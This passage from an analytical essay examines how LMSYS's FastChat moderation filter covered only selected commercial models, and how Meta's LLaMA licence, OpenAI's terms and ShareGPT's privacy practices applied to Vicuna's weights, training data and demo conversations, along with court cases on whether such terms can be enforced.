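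In a later version of the code, found in another copy of FastChat on Hugging Face, the moderation function first checks the model's name against a list whose only entry is "claude". It sends a message to OpenAI for checking only if the message is addressed to Anthropic's Claude, so a message to Vicuna is checked only when the user has sent it to both models at once. A separate Hugging Face project has the same lines alongside its own code, so the restriction probably came from LMSYS and not from the people who copied the software.

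Neither copy has a date, but both include a pop-up showing the website's terms. liunux4odoo's (2023) GitHub thread, *move BaseModelWorker outside serve.model_worker to make it independent*, contains a list of FastChat changes. According to the list, LMSYS added the pop-up between versions 0.2.29 and 0.2.30, and before 13 October 2023. The two copies are therefore probably from that autumn or later.

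By 2024 the list had grown. In a Hugging Face project that reuses FastChat's code, the function checks messages to Claude, GPT, Bard, Mistral Large, Command R and DBRX by default. It also applies a stricter limit for sexual content, which is strictest for Claude. Vicuna is still not on the list, although an operator can turn on moderation for any model. The project's developers may have edited the list, so it is weaker evidence of what LMSYS was running.

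Judging by the copies, LMSYS appears to have limited the filter to certain models at some point between mid-2023 and 2024. The exact date is unknown, and the logs indicate that Vicuna may have gone unfiltered earlier. All the models on the lists come from companies, and LMSYS had added Claude and Bard to its site in version 0.2.9, according to its *Releases*. LMSYS may have filtered these models to meet the companies' conditions or to protect its access to them. Risk is an unlikely reason, because Vicuna complied with flagged requests far more often than Claude or GPT-4 did.

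In April 2026, a flaw that let users bypass FastChat's moderation received the identifier CVE-2026-6608. GitHub's *FastChat Content Moderation Bypass in Arena Side-by-Side Views (Incomplete Fix)* lists versions up to 0.2.36 as affected.

### The demo and the API today

The Vicuna demo grew into Chatbot Arena, which took over its web address. LMSYS later reported on a page for its FastChat package that the site had handled more than 6 million chat requests for over 50 models. The site then moved to a new address under the name LMArena and is now called Arena. Arena's blog still carries the leaderboard updates from 2023, including the one that introduced Vicuna-33B.

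OpenAI's current moderation model is omni-moderation-latest, which is free and checks images as well as text. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, one request can now return a chatbot's answer with scores for both the user's message and the answer. The chatbot still writes its answer, and the developer has to decide whether to show it. In sample code from OpenAI, the program stops if the moderation check fails, while LMSYS's code from mid-2023 would have let the message through.

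## What did the terms allow, and whom did they bind?

People who ran Vicuna on their own computers had no moderation filter, so LMSYS could limit their use only through legal terms. In the post's three-sentence licence section, LMSYS described the demo as "a research preview intended for non-commercial use only" and made it subject to LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms for the data its models generate, and ShareGPT's privacy practices. LMSYS asked readers to report any potential violation and released the code under the Apache License 2.0.

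The post gives conflicting terms for the code. In the opening paragraph, LMSYS offers the code, weights and demo for non-commercial use. The licence section puts the code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell software, provided they keep its notices. A company that wanted the software could reasonably have relied on the licence section, which is more specific because it names an actual licence.

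The licence section does not mention the weights, perhaps because LMSYS had not yet published them when it wrote the post. To find the terms for the weights, users had to look in LMSYS's software documentation, where a later version of the FastChat package page says that Vicuna "should be used under Llama's model license".

### Meta's licence and the delta weights

Under Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, a licensee could copy, distribute and adapt LLaMA "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". Licensees could not pass this permission on, and it ended automatically if they broke the terms. Meta also banned production, military, nuclear, surveillance and biometric uses, along with anything illegal. These restrictions extended to derivative works, which would include Vicuna, and to "any data produced by the Software". Meta decided case by case which researchers got access, according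 to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

Meta's list of prohibited uses left out much of the harmful content that Vicuna produced in later tests. It covered fraud because fraud is illegal, but it did not cover lawful harassment or bad advice about self-harm. LMSYS added no prohibited uses on the model cards.

It is unclear whether Meta's licence permitted a public demo. Many visitors were not doing research, and a website open to everyone looks somewhat like production use. But the visitors never received the model, and LMSYS turned their conversations into published research.

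LMSYS published the first versions of Vicuna as delta weights, the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, which let it share its own work without distributing LLaMA. For example, if fine-tuning changed one of LLaMA's weights from 0.50 to 0.53, LMSYS published only the 0.03. Someone who had LLaMA could run a script to add the differences to all 13 billion weights, but the differences were useless by themselves. LMSYS explained in its FastChat documentation that it released the weights this way "to comply with the LLaMA model license".

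Read strictly, LLaMA's licence allowed a licensee to distribute derivative works for non-commercial research, as long as a copy of the licence and a notice came with them. But LMSYS could not give the recipients any rights to LLaMA. With delta weights, people still had to get LLaMA from Meta, so in principle Meta kept control over who could run Vicuna, though the leak of LLaMA had already weakened that control.

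The conversion also took about 60 GB of memory for the 13B model, or less than 16 GB with a slower option, so people had a good reason to share finished copies. One user added LLaMA-7B to the delta for version 1.1 and uploaded the result, which Hugging Face's *Vicuna-7B* page labels "apache-2.0". The user had no power to grant that licence, because Meta's agreement makes any unauthorised sublicence void. But anyone who found the page saw a complete model under a label that permits commercial use, with no mention of Meta's or OpenAI's conditions. The legal scholars Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, say this kind of relabelling happens regularly.

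LMSYS itself soon stopped using deltas:

| Version | Date | Base model | What LMSYS published | Stated terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 March 2023 (announced) | LLaMA | Delta weights | "Non-commercial use", in the post's opening |
| 1.1 | 12 April 2023 | LLaMA | Delta weights | "Non-commercial license" |
| 1.3 | 22 June 2023 | LLaMA | Complete weights | "Non-commercial license" |
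| 1.5 | 1 August 2023 | Llama 2 | Complete weights | Llama 2 Community License |

Version 1.3 was still based on the original LLaMA, under the same licence, yet LMSYS now gave complete weights to people Meta had never approved. LMSYS listed the change as an update and gave no reason. If Meta's licence had required delta weights in March, it is hard to see why complete weights were acceptable in June.

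The model cards for versions 1.1 and 1.3 describe the licence as "Non-commercial license" without naming the document, so a careful user had to work out that it meant Meta's agreement.

Version 1.5 was the first version of Vicuna that companies could use commercially. Meta had relaxed its terms for Llama 2, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users still needed its permission, as Fortune (2023) reported. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) also added an acceptable use policy that prohibits certain high-risk uses. Meta's policy was the first detailed misuse policy to accompany a Vicuna model. The license also forbade licensees to use Llama 2 or its output to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives.

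But the new base model solved only half of the problem, because LMSYS had again trained on ShareGPT conversations and version 1.5 still learned from ChatGPT's answers. LMSYS named Meta's licence on the model card but left out OpenAI's terms, which it had listed in the post. A company that read only the card would not have known to consider OpenAI's terms.

### Did OpenAI's ban on competing models apply?

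OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), updated two weeks before the Vicuna post, barred customers from using "output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Customers also could not scrape OpenAI's services or extract output automatically, except through the API. If they followed the terms, OpenAI gave them whatever rights it had in the output, and they could use it for any purpose, including sale or publication.

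OpenAI did not define "compete". LMSYS offered Vicuna free as a research project, which suggests that it was not a commercial competitor. But it was a chatbot for much the same tasks as ChatGPT, and LMSYS advertised it in the post's title as having 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The argument that Vicuna was a research project became weaker with version 1.5, which businesses could put into their own products.

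The software developer Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that the ban did not cover conversations that other people had generated and published. Hartford reasons that customers own their output, so they can share it under an open licence, and OpenAI's restrictions do not bind the people who receive it. One weakness in this argument is that OpenAI gave customers those rights only if they complied with its terms.

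Henderson and Lemley reach a similar conclusion with a stronger argument. Unlike copyright, which can be enforced against everyone, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. OpenAI does not claim to own ChatGPT's answers and does not attach a contract to them that would bind whoever receives them later. The ShareGPT users had agreed to the terms, but they had only published their chats, which OpenAI allowed. The scraping ban does not clearly help OpenAI either, because LMSYS collected the conversations from ShareGPT rather than from OpenAI's services.

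LMSYS itself, however, used GPT-4 to grade the answers and OpenAI's moderation API to filter the demo, and under OpenAI's terms anyone who uses its services agrees to its rules. The ban covers "output from the Services" in general, not only output the customer requested. OpenAI could therefore have argued that LMSYS was bound through its own accounts, wherever it had found the conversations. LMSYS could have replied that the terms concern a customer's own dealings with OpenAI and treat answers generated for other users separately. The arguments are more evenly balanced here than in the case Henderson and Lemley describe, where a developer comes across a dataset but has no agreement with the company behind it. LMSYS also strengthened OpenAI's position slightly by listing the terms in its own licence section.

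It is unclear whom OpenAI would have sued. LMSYS began as a collaboration between universities and was not a legal entity until it incorporated as a non-profit in September 2024. In 2023, a claim would probably have had to name individual researchers or their universities.

Others took the ban seriously at the time. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) warned that LLaVA, a model that adds image recognition to Vicuna, raised the same problem with OpenAI's terms because GPT-4 had generated its training data. According to one news report, a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained on output from OpenAI's models. On 29 March 2023, Google denied having done so. LMSYS announced the next day that it had trained Vicuna on such output.

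### Would a court have enforced the terms?

Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of the terms that AI companies attach to their models. They reason that copyright mostly doesn't protect a model's output and may not protect its weights either, so a company must rely on contract law. In the United States, however, federal copyright law overrides ("preempts") state-law claims that amount to copyright claims, and courts disagree about how broadly this rule applies.

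Courts have disagreed about whether such terms can be enforced. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract between two parties differs from a copyright. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected the lyrics site Genius's claim that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court found that it was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California stopped the social network X from using its terms against a company that scraped and sold public posts, because X was creating a private copyright system over material it did not own.

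OpenAI's ban on competing models closely resembles the claims that failed in the two later cases. OpenAI probably has no copyright in ChatGPT's answers, yet it tries to control how people reuse them. Henderson and Lemley consider this kind of clause the most likely to fail. They also object that AI companies defend their own training on other people's material as fair use while forbidding others to learn from theirs.

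A non-commercial condition like Meta's is more likely to hold up than a ban on competition. It resembles a demand for payment from commercial users, which many courts would accept, and a court that followed *ProCD* would almost certainly uphold it against this kind of challenge. Rules against harmful uses also have a better chance, because they protect people from deception or other harm and have little to do with copying. Even these rules could fail if other courts adopted the reasoning in *Bright Data*. Meta's licence sends disputes to courts in San Mateo County, California, and Henderson and Lemley are unsure which approach the federal appeals court for that region would take.

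None of this helps much against someone who downloaded the merged copy with the Apache label, because that person may never have agreed to anything with Meta. Open-source licences normally avoid this problem through copyright, since people who break the conditions lose their permission to copy the work and can be sued for infringement. If weights have no copyright, copying them doesn't require that permission in the first place. Meta's terms therefore bound people who had accepted them, such as the researchers at LMSYS, more firmly than the strangers who were most likely to ignore them.

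Henderson and Lemley accept that this leaves developers with fewer tools against misuse. They would rather legislators decide which uses to prohibit than companies, whose terms can also discourage honest research. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, go further, proposing to void problematic terms and penalise companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

A company can still act without going to court. When Henderson and Lemley wrote their article, no AI developer had sought damages or an injunction over such terms, but some had suspended accounts. A suspension would have hurt LMSYS, which depended on OpenAI for its judge and its filter. OpenAI had reserved the right to cut off a customer immediately for a serious breach. It evidently did not cut off LMSYS, which was still offering GPT-4 on its site that summer. OpenAI's inaction was not permission,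 however, because it had stated that a delay in acting did not waive its rights.

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), published that August, made an exception to the ban on competing models for those that mainly classify or organise data. The exception would not cover a general chatbot like Vicuna. The terms also explicitly prohibited "model extraction or stealing attacks". The ban on competing models is still in OpenAI's *Business terms* as of 2026.

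### The people who wrote the conversations

The third document in the licence section, ShareGPT's privacy practices, concerned the people whose conversations LMSYS had used. LMSYS linked the words "Privacy Practices" to the browser extension's *ShareGPT* listing in the Chrome Web Store. In a version of the listing from June 2023 or later, the developer promises not to sell users' data to third parties outside approved uses, and not to use or transfer it for purposes unrelated to the extension's main function. The wording may have been different when LMSYS collected the data.

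The extension's main function was to create permanent links to ChatGPT conversations that users could share with their "friends", and training a chatbot is a different purpose. But the promise came from ShareGPT's developer, not from LMSYS, which collected the conversations through the site's public interface. It is also debatable whether a developer "transfers" data when outsiders download pages that users have made public. Naming these practices in the licence section therefore gave ShareGPT's users little protection.

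These users may have had stronger rights than OpenAI. Under OpenAI's terms, they owned what they typed, and a long prompt could include their own story, code or business document. Copyright can protect such text even if it doesn't protect ChatGPT's answer. LMSYS would then have needed permission to use it, or a legal exception such as fair use. The licence section mentions OpenAI and ShareGPT but not the users, and LMSYS did not describe asking any of them.

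LMSYS kept the dataset private, which at least avoided spreading personal details further. But users could not check whether it included their conversations or ask for them to be removed.

In a later copy of the server code on Hugging Face, visitors to LMSYS's demo must agree to terms that describe the service as a research preview that has "limited safety measures" and may produce offensive content. They must not use the service for illegal, harmful, violent, racist or sexual purposes. LMSYS also reserves the right to distribute their conversations under a Creative Commons Attribution (CC-BY) or similar licence. CC-BY lets anyone reuse material, even commercially, if they credit the source. The code saves each conversation with the user's IP address.

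This copy of the terms dates from autumn 2023 or later, so the first visitors may have seen different ones. The ban on sexual use had little effect, judging by the thousands of sexual conversations in LMSYS's logs from that summer. The clause on distribution mattered more, because LMSYS later published a million conversations. Demo users who saw the clause had at least been warned, unlike ShareGPT's users.

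The right to publish under CC-BY also conflicted with Meta's licence. Meta's ban on commercial use covered both data produced by LLaMA and derivative works, which arguably included the early Vicuna models' replies, so LMSYS could hardly offer those replies for commercial reuse without breaking the ban. The million conversations also contained answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Other developers could train on this OpenAI output without asking OpenAI, as LMSYS had done with ShareGPT.

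LMArena, the demo's successor, has a more conventional arrangement. Its *Terms of Use Agreement* (2025) is between visitors and a company, Arena Intelligence, Inc.

### Was Vicuna open source?

LMSYS called Vicuna "open-source" in the post's title. That was accurate for the code, but the weights had restrictions on who could use them and for what. Meta also called Llama 2 open source, although Henderson and Lemley question the label because the licence restricts how people use the model. Vicuna 1.5 had the same restrictions, so moving to Llama 2 made Vicuna more widely usable but not open source in the strict sense.

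The European Open Source AI Index rates AI models on 14 aspects of openness. Its Vicuna entry lists the weights and training code as available, describes the code as "quite well-documented", and includes a peer-reviewed paper. But LMSYS withheld the ShareGPT data, Meta did not fully specify LLaMA's training data, the model card is minimal, and there is no datasheet (a standard description of a dataset). The entry is slightly out of date, since it names version 1.5 but gives the licence as non-commercial. Neither that licence nor version 1.5's would meet the index's standard, which requires approved open-source licences for the whole project, including the data.

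LMSYS could fairly claim to be much more open than OpenAI, which had released neither ChatGPT's weights nor its training code. But "open-weight" would have been a more accurate description of Vicuna than "open-source" once the weights were out. In the spring of 2023, a start-up that took "open-source" literally and built a product on the model would have been using LLaMA in a way that Meta prohibited.
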